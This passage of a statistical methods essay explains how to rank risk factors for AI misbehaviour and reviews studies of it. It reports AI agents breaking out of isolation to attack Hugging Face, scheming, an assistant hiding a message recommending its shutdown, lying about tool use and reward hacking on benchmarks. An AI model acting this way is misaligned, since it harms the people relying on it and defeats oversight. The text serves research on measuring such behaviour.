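The rare factor is present in 5% of harmful sessions and 0.05% of harmless ones, so its AUC is 0.5 + (0.05 − 0.0005)/2, or about 0.525. Factor A has the same AUC. The table compares the two factors by other scores, each measured against a baseline that forecasts a 1% chance of harm for every session. A nat is the unit of log loss calculated with natural logarithms.

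| | Rare factor | Factor A |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with the factor | 100 | 50,050 |
| Harmful sessions among them | 50 | 550 |
| AUC | 0.525 | 0.525 |
| Fall in total log loss | 163 nats | 5 nats |
| Fall in total squared error | 24.0 | 0.1 |
| Harmful sessions found in 100 reviews | 50 | 1.1 |
| Harmful sessions found in 10,000 reviews | 144 | 110 |
| Harmful sessions found in 50,000 reviews | 525 | 549 |

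Most of the 163-nat reduction in loss comes from the 50 harmful sessions with the rare factor. Their forecasts rise from 1% to 50%, which lowers the loss by ln(50), or 3.9 nats, per session and 196 nats in total. The 50 harmless sessions with the factor also get a forecast of 50%, which raises the loss by 34 nats. Forecasts for the other 99,900 sessions barely change, lowering the loss by about 1 nat. Factor A changes every forecast, but only from 1% to 1.1% or 0.9%.

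The last three rows show why the two factors tie in AUC. A team that can open only 100 sessions finds 50 harmful ones with the rare factor and about one with factor A. After those 100, a team using the rare factor is choosing at random. Factor A keeps a slight advantage over random choice through half of the log, and it overtakes the rare factor at about 33,000 reviews. The AUC gives weight to every possible number of reviews, including numbers too large for any team to complete.

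Precision and recall at a fixed review budget avoid this. Precision is the share of reviewed sessions that turn out harmful, and recall is the share of all harmful sessions that the reviewers find. With 100 reviews, the rare factor has a precision of 50% and a recall of 5%, while factor A has 1.1% and 0.11%. These figures are most useful to a monitoring team that knows its budget. They are a poor basis for a general list of risk factors because they change with the budget and don't reflect how sessions below the cut-off are ranked.

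The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for harm and 0 for no harm. It also puts the rare factor far ahead. But when harm occurs, it penalises an extremely low forecast hardly more than a low one. The squared error for a harmful session is 0.980 after a forecast of 1% and 0.9998 after a forecast of 0.01%, while the log losses are 4.6 and 9.2. The log loss is the better measure if missing a rare harm is serious.

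Log loss has the opposite weakness, because it becomes infinite if a model gives zero probability of harm to even one session that turns out to be harmful. This can easily happen with rare factors. If a training set contains three sessions with the factor and all three are harmless, an unpenalised logistic regression will forecast a risk of effectively zero for the next one. Penalised regression prevents such extreme forecasts by pulling the weights towards zero. The theory behind the intervals of Williamson and colleagues also requires predicted probabilities to stay at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1 when the score uses log loss.

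Classification accuracy would be useless for measuring either factor's contribution here. Always predicting "harmless" is right in 99% of sessions, and neither factor raises any group's risk above 50%, so using either one would not improve accuracy.

Unlike the AUC, log loss and the Brier score also depend on calibration, which is the agreement between predicted and observed risk. Forecasting 2% for every session when the true rate is 1% raises the total log loss by 312 nats, almost twice the reduction from the rare factor. A difference in calibration between the models with and without a factor could therefore be mistaken for a predictive gain. Efthimiou and colleagues recommend comparing the average forecast with the observed rate, then plotting observed against predicted risk. When harm is rare, the high end of that plot depends on very few cases. Among 100 sessions with a forecast of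 50%, the observed rate of harm has a standard error of five percentage points.

The same guide suggests that analysts consider removing predictors that are present in only a few people, unless earlier evidence shows that they are strong. Applying that advice mechanically to AI logs would remove the rare factor. A better rule is to count the harmful cases with the factor. Fifty are enough to estimate its effect fairly well, but if there are only two or three, the analyst could report the factor separately as unmeasured.

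Log loss from models with checked calibration is the best single measure for a general ranking. The AUC can be reported with it to show how much of the harm a factor helps to separate from harmless behaviour, as long as readers know that the AUC undervalues rare but strong warning signs.

### How certain is a rank?

Pairing makes these comparisons much more precise. In the 100,000 sessions, the baseline's total log loss has a 95% margin of about ±283 nats, mostly because the number of harmful sessions varies by chance. That variation affects both models in the same way, so it nearly cancels in the difference between their losses. If we treat the fitted weights as fixed, the gain from the rare factor has a margin of only ±55 nats, with an interval from 108 to 218.

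For factor A, the paired interval runs from about −1 to 11, which includes zero even though the association has a p-value of 0.002. These results are compatible because a weak factor's predictive gain shrinks with the square of its weight, while the standard error of the gain shrinks only in proportion to the weight. The ratio of gain to standard error is therefore about half the association's $z$, or 1.6 instead of 3.15. So the advice of Pepe and colleagues to test the association once and then estimate the gain applies here too.

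The usual confidence interval breaks down when a factor's importance is exactly zero, because the gain and its standard error both go to zero. Williamson and colleagues solve this by estimating the score with the factor on one part of the data and the score without it on another. This makes the two estimates independent, so the test is valid even for a useless factor. However, each estimate uses fewer cases, and the two scores can no longer be compared case by case. Their method can also test whether the importance exceeds a minimum useful value.

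Cross-validation can also make confidence intervals too narrow if they treat the held-out losses as independent, because each case helps to train the models that score the others. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, simulated 90 cases with 1,000 features, of which four mattered. Intervals designed to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach the intended rate. Their remedy, nested cross-validation, repeats cross-validation inside many subsamples to measure how much its estimates vary. Their simulation is extreme, with far more features than cases, so the problem should be much smaller for a log with thousands of sessions and a dozen factors.

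They also proved that, for linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average error of models fitted to many samples from the same population better than it estimates the error of the particular model being tested. This is a drawback for a company about to deploy one monitor, but it suits a researcher ranking factors, because the ranking should hold for other samples too.

Those results concern the error of one model. *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation* (Bayle, Janson and Mackey, 2025) examines the difference in error between two lasso regressions with slightly different penalties. The standard interval was accurate for each regression's error, but the interval for the difference failed to contain the true difference far too often. More data may not fix this, because the two models become so similar that the true difference shrinks faster than the instability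 of the fits. The proof covers changes in penalty, not added factors, but adding a factor that barely improves prediction also produces two nearly identical models. Intervals for the lowest-ranked factors therefore deserve less trust than intervals for the highest-ranked ones.

An interval for each gain still doesn't show how secure a factor's place in the list is. For that, the analyst can bootstrap the ranks:

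1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the original sessions, with replacement. If the sessions come in clusters, as with the 200 agents of Jiang and Colditz, draw whole agents.
2. Repeat the entire procedure on the new sample, including any tuning and selection, and rank the factors.
3. Do this several hundred times and report the range of ranks for each factor.

A bootstrap sample contains some sessions more than once. If copies of the same session land in both the training and test sets, the model is tested on a case it has already seen. One way to avoid this is to fit the models on the resampled sessions and score them on the roughly 37% of sessions that were not drawn.

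By log loss, the gap between the rare factor and factor A is 158 nats with a standard error of about 28, so the rare factor would come first in practically every resample. By AUC, the gap is 0.0003, with a standard error of about 0.009 if the two factors are independent, so each would come first in about half of resamples. A published list ranked by AUC should show them as tied.

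## Which cases should be held out?

Held-out cases should be new in the same way as the cases the decision will apply to. "Out-of-sample" can mean new sessions of models the analyst already has data on, or it can mean new tasks, new model families or later releases. A factor may predict well on one kind of new case and badly on another, so its rank can depend on which cases the analyst holds out.

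### Matching the split to the decision

| Decision | Cases to hold out |
|---|---|
| Which sessions should a monitoring team open next week? | Later sessions of the same models |
| Can an existing agent take on a new kind of work? | Whole tasks |
| Which factors should a regulator ask every developer to control? | Whole families of models |
| Is the next model safe to release? | The latest releases, with only earlier ones used for training |

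A family is a group of models that share a developer and much of their training. If an analyst holds out one model but trains on another from the same family, the result is weak evidence about other developers' models.

An invented log contains 1,000 sessions from each of two models. Harm occurred in 20% of model A's sessions and 2% of model B's. Users wrote their instructions as numbered steps in 90% of model A's sessions and 10% of model B's, but within each model this format was equally common in harmful and harmless sessions. With both models, the agent held production credentials in 40% of harmful sessions and 20% of harmless ones.

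| | Numbered steps | Production credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions with the factor | 182 of 220 | 88 of 220 |
| Harmless sessions with the factor | 818 of 1,780 | 356 of 1,780 |
| AUC with random sessions held out | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| AUC with one model held out | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The format predicts harm only because it indicates which model is running. That helps a team that monitors the same two models but can't see their names, so a random split gives that team the right ranking. The format is useless for judging sessions of a third model. Including the model's name in the baseline would also expose the problem, because the format then wouldn't improve predictions even for randomly held-out sessions.

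To test factors that describe the model itself, such as its size, the analyst has to hold out several models at once and score their sessions together. A single held-out model has only one size, so size can't separate its harmful sessions from its harmless ones.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compared two ways of splitting a collection of about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. The task was to detect malicious prompts, such as attempts to hijack an agent, from the internal activity of a language model reading them. This meant predicting a property of the prompt rather than the model's behaviour, but the problem of choosing a split is the same. Ordinary cross-validation gave an AUC of 0.996. Holding out one whole dataset at a time reduced it to 0.912, and with three other language models the AUC fell by between 8 and 16.5 percentage points.

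Many of the datasets contained only malicious or only benign prompts, so a classifier could do well by recognising a dataset's style. A separate classifier correctly identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. Accuracy also fell by 12.5 points on five datasets that contained both kinds of prompt, so dataset style isn't the whole explanation.

Fomin also found that, for 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights, removing a single dataset from the training data cut the weight by at least half or reversed its sign. With other cut-offs, the share of features counted as unstable ranges from 14% to 56%. When Fomin discounted each feature according to how much of its weight survived these removals, the list of the 20 most influential features changed for 98% of prompts. But deleting the 14 unstable features hardly changed the AUC, because other features contained the same information,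 so Fomin doesn't claim that the unstable features caused the gap.

Averaging also obscured large differences. On one held-out dataset of attacks, a classifier built on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of them, while one built on the smaller Qwen-3.5-2B detected none. An analyst should therefore report the score for each held-out group as well as the average.

### How much information is in 23,000 runs?

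Runs of the same model tend to resemble each other, so each extra run adds less information than a run of a new model would. The design effect measures this loss:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of runs per model and $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs of the same model. The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each run's outcome has variance $v$, the sum of $m$ outcomes has variance $mv + m(m-1)\rho v$, which is $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times the variance for independent runs.

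Suppose a tester runs 23 models, the number in the study by Järviniemi and colleagues, 1,000 times each, and the correlation between runs of the same model is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.1 = 100.9. Dividing 23,000 runs by 100.9 gives 228, so the runs estimate the average rate of harm about as precisely as 228 independent runs would. If that rate is 10%, the estimate's 95% margin of error is about ±3.9 percentage points, but treating the runs as independent would give ±0.4. A correlation of 0.1 isn't extreme. At a 10% average, it means the models' own rates have a standard deviation of about 9.5 percentage points.

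| Runs per model | Total runs | Equivalent independent runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 230 | 121 |
| 100 | 2,300 | 211 |
| 1,000 | 23,000 | 228 |
| 10,000 | 230,000 | 230 |

Adding more runs cannot raise the last column above 230, which is 23 divided by 0.1. Doubling the number of models to 46, with only 100 runs each, would raise it to 422.

The full penalty applies to factors that are constant within a model, such as its size. An analyst who ignored the clustering would make the standard error for size about ten times too small, and could report a $z$ of 5 when the correct value is 0.5. Prompt wording is mostly exempt if the tester varies it within every model, because each model then serves as its own comparison. But if the effect of wording differs between models, the accuracy of a forecast for a new model still depends on how many models the tester has tried.

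The same reasoning applies to test questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Confidence intervals are wider for the population, and some pairs of models differed significantly on the benchmark questions but not on the population. Repeating questions improves the estimate of population accuracy only up to a point. NIST compared two tasks on which the models averaged about 83%, word problems about small tables and logic puzzles. The models answered each table question more consistently than each logic puzzle, but their scores varied more from one table question to another. With a fixed budget, an evaluator should therefore use more new questions and fewer repeats for the table task than for the logic puzzles.

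### One attack or 700?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must attack a program through a specified weakness. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face.

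A table of sessions could record this attack as 700 harmful cases or as one. Under the design effect formula, 700 agents provide as much information as one independent case if the correlation between them is 1, two cases if it is 0.5, and about ten if it is 0.1. The evidence suggests a high correlation. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack gathered pace, over 90% quickly joined it. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one research model. When Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random, nine had received work that traced back to a single coordinating agent.

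This incident is only one case for a researcher studying how often large evaluations lead to coordinated attacks. For a researcher studying which agents join an attack once they learn of it, the individual agents do provide information, although fewer than 54 of the 533 failed to join quickly and all of them were exposed to the same board. A random split would be a mistake for either purpose, because agents in the training and test sets would have read the same messages. A phrase from the board could then predict participation almost perfectly but be useless for predicting the next attack. The analyst should keep one row per agent, add a column that identifies the incident, and hold out whole incidents, which requires data on more than one incident.

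The transcripts also lack a comparison group. OpenAI selected most of them by searching for contact with the board, so they can't show how the 1,200 agents differed from the tens of thousands of others. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible by the intended route. To measure how strongly an impossible task predicts joining, a researcher would need to know how common such tasks were among agents that never found the board. A random sample of a few hundred of those agents would be enough for a first estimate.

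### Leakage

Leakage can make a held-out score too high even if the analyst chose the right kind of split. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) defines leakage as a spurious relationship between the factors and the outcome that arises from how researchers collect, sample or process the data. The relationship won't exist in the cases that the claim is about, so leakage usually makes predictions look better than they are. Kapoor and Narayanan found published reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. They started from papers that had already identified errors, so their results show that leakage is widespread but not what share of all studies have it.

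Three of the eight types of leakage that Kapoor and Narayanan describe are especially likely in studies of AI misbehaviour.

**Near-duplicate prompts.** Testers often write many variants of one scenario. A random split puts variants of the same scenario in both the training and test sets, so a model can score well by recognising the scenario. Deleting exact duplicates doesn't solve this. The analyst should hold out all the variants of a scenario together, which is called block cross-validation. Overlap between training and test prompts isn't leakage if new cases will overlap with the training prompts in the same way. For example, a company whose users send the same 50 requests every day can reasonably test its monitor on repeats of those requests.

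**Factors recorded after the act.** Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient took drugs for it. Similarly, a command to restore files from a backup would predict a harmful deletion very well, but it appears in an agent's log only after the deletion. LLM judges can cause a less obvious version of this problem. If one judge reads the whole transcript and labels both the factor ("the agent was careless") and the harm, seeing the harm may influence how it labels the factor. Having a separate judge label the factor after reading only the part before the act would avoid this.

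Cross-validation can overstate a feature's accuracy if the analyst selected the feature using all the data. Suppose an analyst has 100 harmful and 100 harmless sessions and records 1,000 features of the prompts. Each feature is present in about half of the sessions, and none is related to harm. By chance, the feature that correlates most strongly with harm will typically have an AUC of about 0.61. If the analyst picks that feature using all 200 sessions and then cross-validates, the held-out AUC will still be about 0.61, because the analyst used the held-out sessions to choose it. If the analyst instead chose a feature separately within each training set, the average held-out AUC would fall to about 0.5.

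Excluding difficult cases also leads researchers to overestimate accuracy. Kapoor and Narayanan describe research on diagnosing autism that left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. A researcher who drops every transcript on which two LLM judges disagree could make the same mistake.

Leakage also explains the apparent success of complex models of civil war, including the random forest by Muchlinski and colleagues. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, an earlier version of their paper, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) traced the errors in four studies. Muchlinski and colleagues had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. Two other teams had misused a dataset with filled-in values, and a fourth had included proxies for the outcome. After correction, none of the complex models was substantively better than logistic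 regression.

One safeguard is a "lock box", a set of cases that nobody uses until the final evaluation. *The effects of data leakage on connectome-based machine learning models*, a paper on brain imaging, recommends either a lock box or a test on a completely separate dataset. A lock box keeps the held-out cases from influencing which factors are selected, but it can't protect against a factor recorded after the harmful behaviour, because the held-out cases will include that factor too.

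### Forecasting a model before its release

The hardest split in the first table is the one between past and future releases. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested a method for it at OpenAI:

1. Take a random sample of real conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
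3. Use LLM judges to label the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about the results of a tool.
4. Treat the share of replies with each misbehaviour as a forecast of its rate after release.
5. After the release, apply the same judges to real conversations and compare the rates.

They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. The data exclude business accounts and coding agents. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts before the release. They then improved the method and froze a new set of forecasts on 20 April 2026, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes.

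Across 60 pairs of a misbehaviour and a release, the correlation between the predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some misbehaviours are more than 100 times as common as others, and any forecast that gets this right will have a high correlation. Calculated from the published rates for GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2.

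Williams and colleagues found that the simulation predicted the direction of change better than OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Among rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), against 7 of 13 (54%) for the existing tests. Three of the tests' six misses concerned extremism, where no model had failed any test prompt, so the tests gave no direction. Without those cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the tests in 7 of 10. With small changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the tests in 16 of 27.

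### Why the baseline matters

"No change" is a naive baseline, a forecast that requires no analysis. Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat it for GPT-5.4. The simulation had the lower log loss for 11 of the 20 misbehaviours, but its average log loss was slightly higher than the baseline's, and the hypothesis test gave a p-value of 0.66. The table shows some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

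| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual ("no change") | GPT-5.4, simulated | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |

The simulation predicted that lying about tools would triple. It was badly wrong about calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as though it had run a search. Its forecast was 21 times too low, whereas a forecast of no change would have been about three times too low.

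A p-value of 0.66 isn't evidence that the simulation is useless. The result depends heavily on one misbehaviour, fabricated facts, without which the simulation would have had the lower average loss. It also depends on recording the baseline correctly. The team first entered the GPT-5.2 rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. This error made "no change" look much worse than it was, and the simulation appeared to be ahead, with a p-value of 0.20.

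The simulation was most useful when rates changed a lot. It beat a forecast of "no change" for 8 of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9, measured by the ratio between forecast and outcome. A developer can't know before the release which rates will change that much. The method therefore seems able to warn of large changes but not yet better as a general forecast than the previous model's record.

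The largest errors arose mainly because the simulated tools and settings differed from the real ones, not because the conversations were old. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer prompts from its own deployment, these errors mostly remained. Changing only the source of the prompts never changed a rate by more than a factor of about 2.5. Forecasts were still less accurate with much older prompts. They were off by an average factor of 2.44 with public conversations from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 with recent OpenAI data.

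Another advantage of real prompts is that models are less likely to take them for tests. A language model asked to spot tests identified at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional evaluations, but classed only 5.4% of real conversations as tests. The rate for simulated conversations was close to that for real ones. If models behave differently when they recognise a test, a factor's rank in traditional evaluations may differ from its rank in deployment, even if the analyst holds out whole tasks or families.

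The study forecasts rates and doesn't rank factors, but a ranking for future releases needs the same kind of baseline. The analyst can start with a statistical model fitted to earlier releases, which assumes that each factor's association with harm will stay the same, and check whether adding a factor or refitting a weight improves its predictions. For new sessions of known models, the baseline is each model's own past rate of harm. For a new family, which has no past rate, it is the average rate across the other families.

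## What have experiments on AI misbehaviour found?

In five studies from 2026, researchers varied goals, prompts, tasks or training data. Misbehaviour depended heavily on the task and, in two of the studies, on whether the prompt gave the agent a goal. Threats and pressure mattered much less, and instructions not to misbehave had mixed results. The researchers tested few of these findings on tasks or models they hadn't already used.

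### Twelve factors assigned at random

The largest of these experiments is by Järviniemi and colleagues, who collected 628,653 runs of 23 models. They built 11 environments, each with an opportunity for what they call unsanctioned behaviour. In one, an AI assistant sorting a chief executive's messages can hide one that recommends discontinuing the assistant. In another, a user asks the assistant to send a colleague an email opposing a purchase of GPUs (the chips that run AI models), and the unsanctioned behaviour is failing to send it. An LLM judge labelled 21% of the runs unsanctioned.

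| Strategic factors | Values | Non-strategic factors | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt gives the AI a goal | 2 | Instruction against misaligned action | 5 |
| The AI's goal conflicts with people's goals | 2 | Instruction to act independently or consult | 5 |
| Threat to the AI | 3 | Instruction on how to reason | 6 |
| People will review its actions | 2 | Amount of irrelevant content | 2 |
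| The action would achieve its aim | 2 | Date of the scenario | 8 |
| Claimed privacy of its reasoning | 8 | Name of the tag around its reasoning | 8 |

The strategic factors change how much an agent with a goal would gain or risk by misbehaving. They come from the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals would adopt some of the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding shutdown. Järviniemi and colleagues describe the division into two groups as a judgement call.

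They drew each factor's value independently of the others and fitted a Bayesian logistic regression. The regression has a separate intercept for each combination of model and environment, and a separate weight for each value of each factor. Every weight starts with a prior distribution, here centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, which is then updated with the data. The prior keeps the weights from becoming extreme when a model rarely misbehaves.

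### The largest and smallest effects

Goal instructions, goal conflict, instructions against misaligned action, and instructions about acting independently had the largest effects. When goal instructions or goal conflict had a significant effect within one model and environment, they increased misbehaviour in 92% of cases. Threats to the AI and claims about the privacy of its reasoning had less consistent effects.

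Whether an action would work made little difference to how readily models took it. For example, withholding an email achieves nothing if the user is due to meet the recipient later that day, but models withheld it almost as readily. Järviniemi and colleagues see this as some evidence that the models weren't acting mainly to bring about the consequences. The evidence is weak, because the models may have missed the clue that the action wouldn't work. The clue was often a single calendar entry, while goal conflicts took up several paragraphs.

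One of the smallest effects was statistically significant but had almost no practical importance. Researchers had suspected that models behave differently when a prompt uses the tag "SCRATCHPAD_REASONING", which is common in published alignment tests. In the most capable quarter of models, the tag very probably had some effect, but it was small.

The environment predicted unsanctioned behaviour much better than a typical factor could. The rate of this behaviour ranged from 5% to 51% across environments, and from 4% to 48% across models. The environment alone has an AUC of 0.77, calculated from the published counts. A yes/no factor that doubled the odds and was present in half of the runs would have an AUC of only about 0.58 at the same overall rate. The 0.77 applies only to this mixture of environments, because the team ran some combinations far more often than others.

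The high rank of goal conflict also depends on the environment. Goal conflict had its largest effects in the newest Claude models, and these came mostly from the GPU environment, where those models almost never withheld the email unless there was a goal conflict. In a typical transcript, Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the user its concerns and asked whether to go ahead, as a cautious human assistant might. When Järviniemi and colleagues excluded this environment and three others with ambiguous outcomes, the effects of goal instructions and goal conflict became much smaller in the more capable half of the models. The other factors' effects stayed similar.

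### How the strategic share works

To compare the two groups of factors, Järviniemi and colleagues fitted four regressions for each model. Their log-likelihoods are $A$ with only the strategic factors, $B$ with only the non-strategic ones, $C$ with all 12, and $D$ with intercepts alone. Subtracting $D$ from the others gives the gains $A'$, $B'$ and $C'$. The index is

$$\text{strategic share} = \frac{A' - B' + C'}{2C'}$$

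This is a Shapley value for two groups, divided by the total gain, $C'$. If the strategic factors enter the regression first, they add $A'$. If they enter second, they add $C' - B'$, the full regression's gain over the non-strategic one. Averaging the two and dividing by $C'$ gives the index, $(A' + C' - B')/(2C')$.

Suppose $A' = 60$, $B' = 50$ and $C' = 100$. The strategic factors add 60 if they enter first and 50 if they enter second, an average of 55, so their share is 0.55. The non-strategic factors add 50 or 40, so their share is 0.45. The separate gains add up to 110, so the groups overlap by 10, and the index divides this overlap equally between them. Random assignment should make the overlap small. With no overlap, $C' = A' + B'$ and the index reduces to $A'/C'$.

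For the 17 models with enough data, the strategic share averaged slightly over half and was mostly between 30% and 70%. It didn't clearly rise or fall as models became more capable. Järviniemi and colleagues say they are unsure how to interpret the numbers. The index is hard to interpret partly because it doesn't depend on how well the factors predict. Gains of 0.6, 0.5 and 1 nats would also give 0.55, even though 12 factors that together gained 1 nat over thousands of runs would be useless.

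The team ran some combinations of factors 30 times each to estimate how accurate the best possible forecast based on the factors could be, and reported the results in an appendix. A regression on the 12 factors plus details specific to each environment captured about half of the achievable improvement on average. The 12 factors alone often captured much less. These estimates are rough, because they cover only a few models and environments, and one exceeded 100%.

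### Were the gains held out?

The gains in the strategic share are in-sample, and Järviniemi and colleagues report no held-out score in the paper or its appendices. They write that they should have corrected for the number of weights with a Bayesian criterion related to the AIC, but noticed this too late to refit the regressions. They expect the correction would have raised the strategic share slightly.

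The correction changes the strategic share less when there is more data. A factor with eight values needs seven free weights, so the strategic factors have 13 in total and the non-strategic ones have 28. The AIC subtracts one from the log-likelihood for each weight. In the example, this reduces the gains to 47, 22 and 59, and the strategic share rises from 0.55 to 0.71. If the original gains were ten times larger, the share would rise only to 0.56. The priors restrain the weights, so the right correction would be somewhat smaller. The share could still change a lot for a model that rarely misbehaves.

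Factors with many values cause a similar problem in the team's other measure of importance, which adds up the absolute sizes of a factor's weights. A yes/no factor that doubles the odds scores 0.69. The date has eight weights, and if chance alone moved them an average of 0.1 from zero, the date would score 0.8 and rank higher. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that this measure is more useful for comparing models than for comparing factors. Counting how often a factor has any significant effect also favours factors with many values, because eight values can be paired in 28 ways and a yes/no factor allows only one comparison.

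The strategic share also depends on how often the team used each value. They included a goal instruction in 89% of runs because they expected it to produce more of the behaviour they wanted to study. For a weak factor, the log-likelihood gain is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of runs with the factor. An even split would have made the gain from a goal instruction about two and a half times as large, but wouldn't have changed the odds ratio, apart from random error. A ranking by predictive gain therefore depends on the mixture of cases, which the researchers chose in this experiment.

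### Tests selected because models misbehaved

Early versions of the environments typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour, so Järviniemi and colleagues changed them until some appeared. This creates a risk of circular analysis, which was also the problem in their earlier example of the discontinuation threat.

Suppose the model in that example misbehaves in 5% of runs whatever the prompt, and the researcher runs 20 versions of her test 20 times each. The version with the most misbehaviour will typically show it in three of its 20 runs, or 15%. Without the threat, the rate will be about 5%, so the threat will seem to have tripled the rate even though it had no effect.

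Fresh runs of the winning version with the threat still in place would reveal this mistake, but not whether she had found wording that works only in combination with the threat. To reduce this second risk, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their changes on randomly chosen combinations of factors and randomly chosen models. They still used the combinations they expected to produce misbehaviour more often, and they acknowledge that this could make the rates for rarer combinations look too low. They think the remaining bias is small, but say it is unclear how well the results apply to more natural settings.

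Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) selected the tests in *SchemeArena* more directly by outcome. They studied scheming, in which an agent secretly pursues a goal that conflicts with its assigned task. Language models generated candidate scenarios, and four models then attempted each one with a long-term goal and a light hint in the prompt. The team kept a scenario only if at least one of the four models schemed, which left 400 scenarios.

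With no goal, pressure or hint, agents schemed in 22% to 32% of runs, depending on the model. A long-term goal raised the rate to between 74% and 81% in four of the models, while pressure alone raised it by only 2 to 8.5 percentage points. If a factor were present in half the runs, a rise from 27% to 78% would give an AUC of about 0.76, and a rise from 27% to 32% would give about 0.53.

Goals probably do have a larger effect than pressure, but the estimate for goals is probably too high. The team had discarded every scenario in which a goal and a hint produced no scheming. If those were half of the candidates, the average effect across all candidates would be about half as large. The definition of scheming also overlaps with the goal factor, because it requires pursuing an aim beyond the immediate task as well as acting covertly.

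The labels also need checking. Ruan and colleagues compared their automated monitor with human judgements and report an accuracy of 83.03%, a precision of 83.03% and a recall of 100%. These figures are only possible together if the monitor labelled every trajectory in the comparison as scheming. The comparison therefore gives no evidence that the monitor can recognise harmless trajectories, and false alarms could explain some of the scheming it reported when all the factors were absent.

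Choosing questions by their results has a similar effect. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, a result known as emergent misalignment. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), Betley and colleagues got their headline figure of 20% misaligned answers from eight questions they picked after seeing which ones produced interesting answers. The rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

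Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the training and tested for emergent misalignment with a new benchmark of 240 unfinished sentences. It appeared again in GPT-4o, so it wasn't merely a result of the original choice of questions. But only two of the 12 open models they trained showed it with both random seeds. Someone who had studied only GPT-4o would have greatly overestimated how common it is.

They also found that larger models were more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and effect across 13 models (p = 0.012). Size accounts for 45% of the variation in this sample. A standard correction for fitting a line to 13 points lowers the expected figure for similar new models to about 36%, which would still be useful. The two largest models both came from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so if the researchers held out DeepSeek's models, they would have to extrapolate from 235 billion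 parameters to 671 billion. The correlation was stronger, at 0.90, when the harmful training data were medical instead of code. This supports the finding in a second domain but doesn't test how well size predicts the effect in a new family of models.

### When the model suspects a test

Tests that researchers have altered to produce misbehaviour may also be easier for models to recognise as tests. Järviniemi and colleagues could read the written reasoning of only some models, and they searched it for statements that the scenario might be a test. Such statements appeared in 30% of the Claude Opus 4.5 transcripts they checked, and were also common in those of other recent Claude models. For models from other developers, the few apparent cases were ambiguous or false alarms.

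Goal conflicts and threats raised the odds of suspicion that the scenario was artificial, at most doubling them. Part of their effect on behaviour might therefore come from this suspicion, but the data were too weak to show whether it changed behaviour.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also affect how its behaviour is labelled. In one transcript, Claude Haiku 4.5 identified the scenario as a test and declined to take part. The judge recorded this as unsanctioned behaviour because the model hadn't reported the security incident in the scenario. A positive label therefore doesn't always indicate an attempt to deceive.

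### A significant prompt and a predictive task

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) measured reward hacking in seven AI agents that were building statistical models. Each task contained a shortcut that improved the score on a public test but was useless on hidden data. In the first family of tasks, the same users or devices appeared in the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up their usual values. In the second, the training data contained near-copies of the test cases. In the third, the labels were coin flips, so no honest method could beat 50%.

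Half of the runs included a prompt warning against such shortcuts. Two LLM judges classified an average of 57.1% of the 1,258 runs as reward hacking. The rate was 60.2% without the warning and 54.0% with it, a difference of 6.21 percentage points (p = 0.001). The AUCs in the table are calculated from the published rates, assuming equal numbers of runs for each value of a factor.

| Factor | Lowest rate | Highest rate | In-sample AUC |
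|---|---|---|---|
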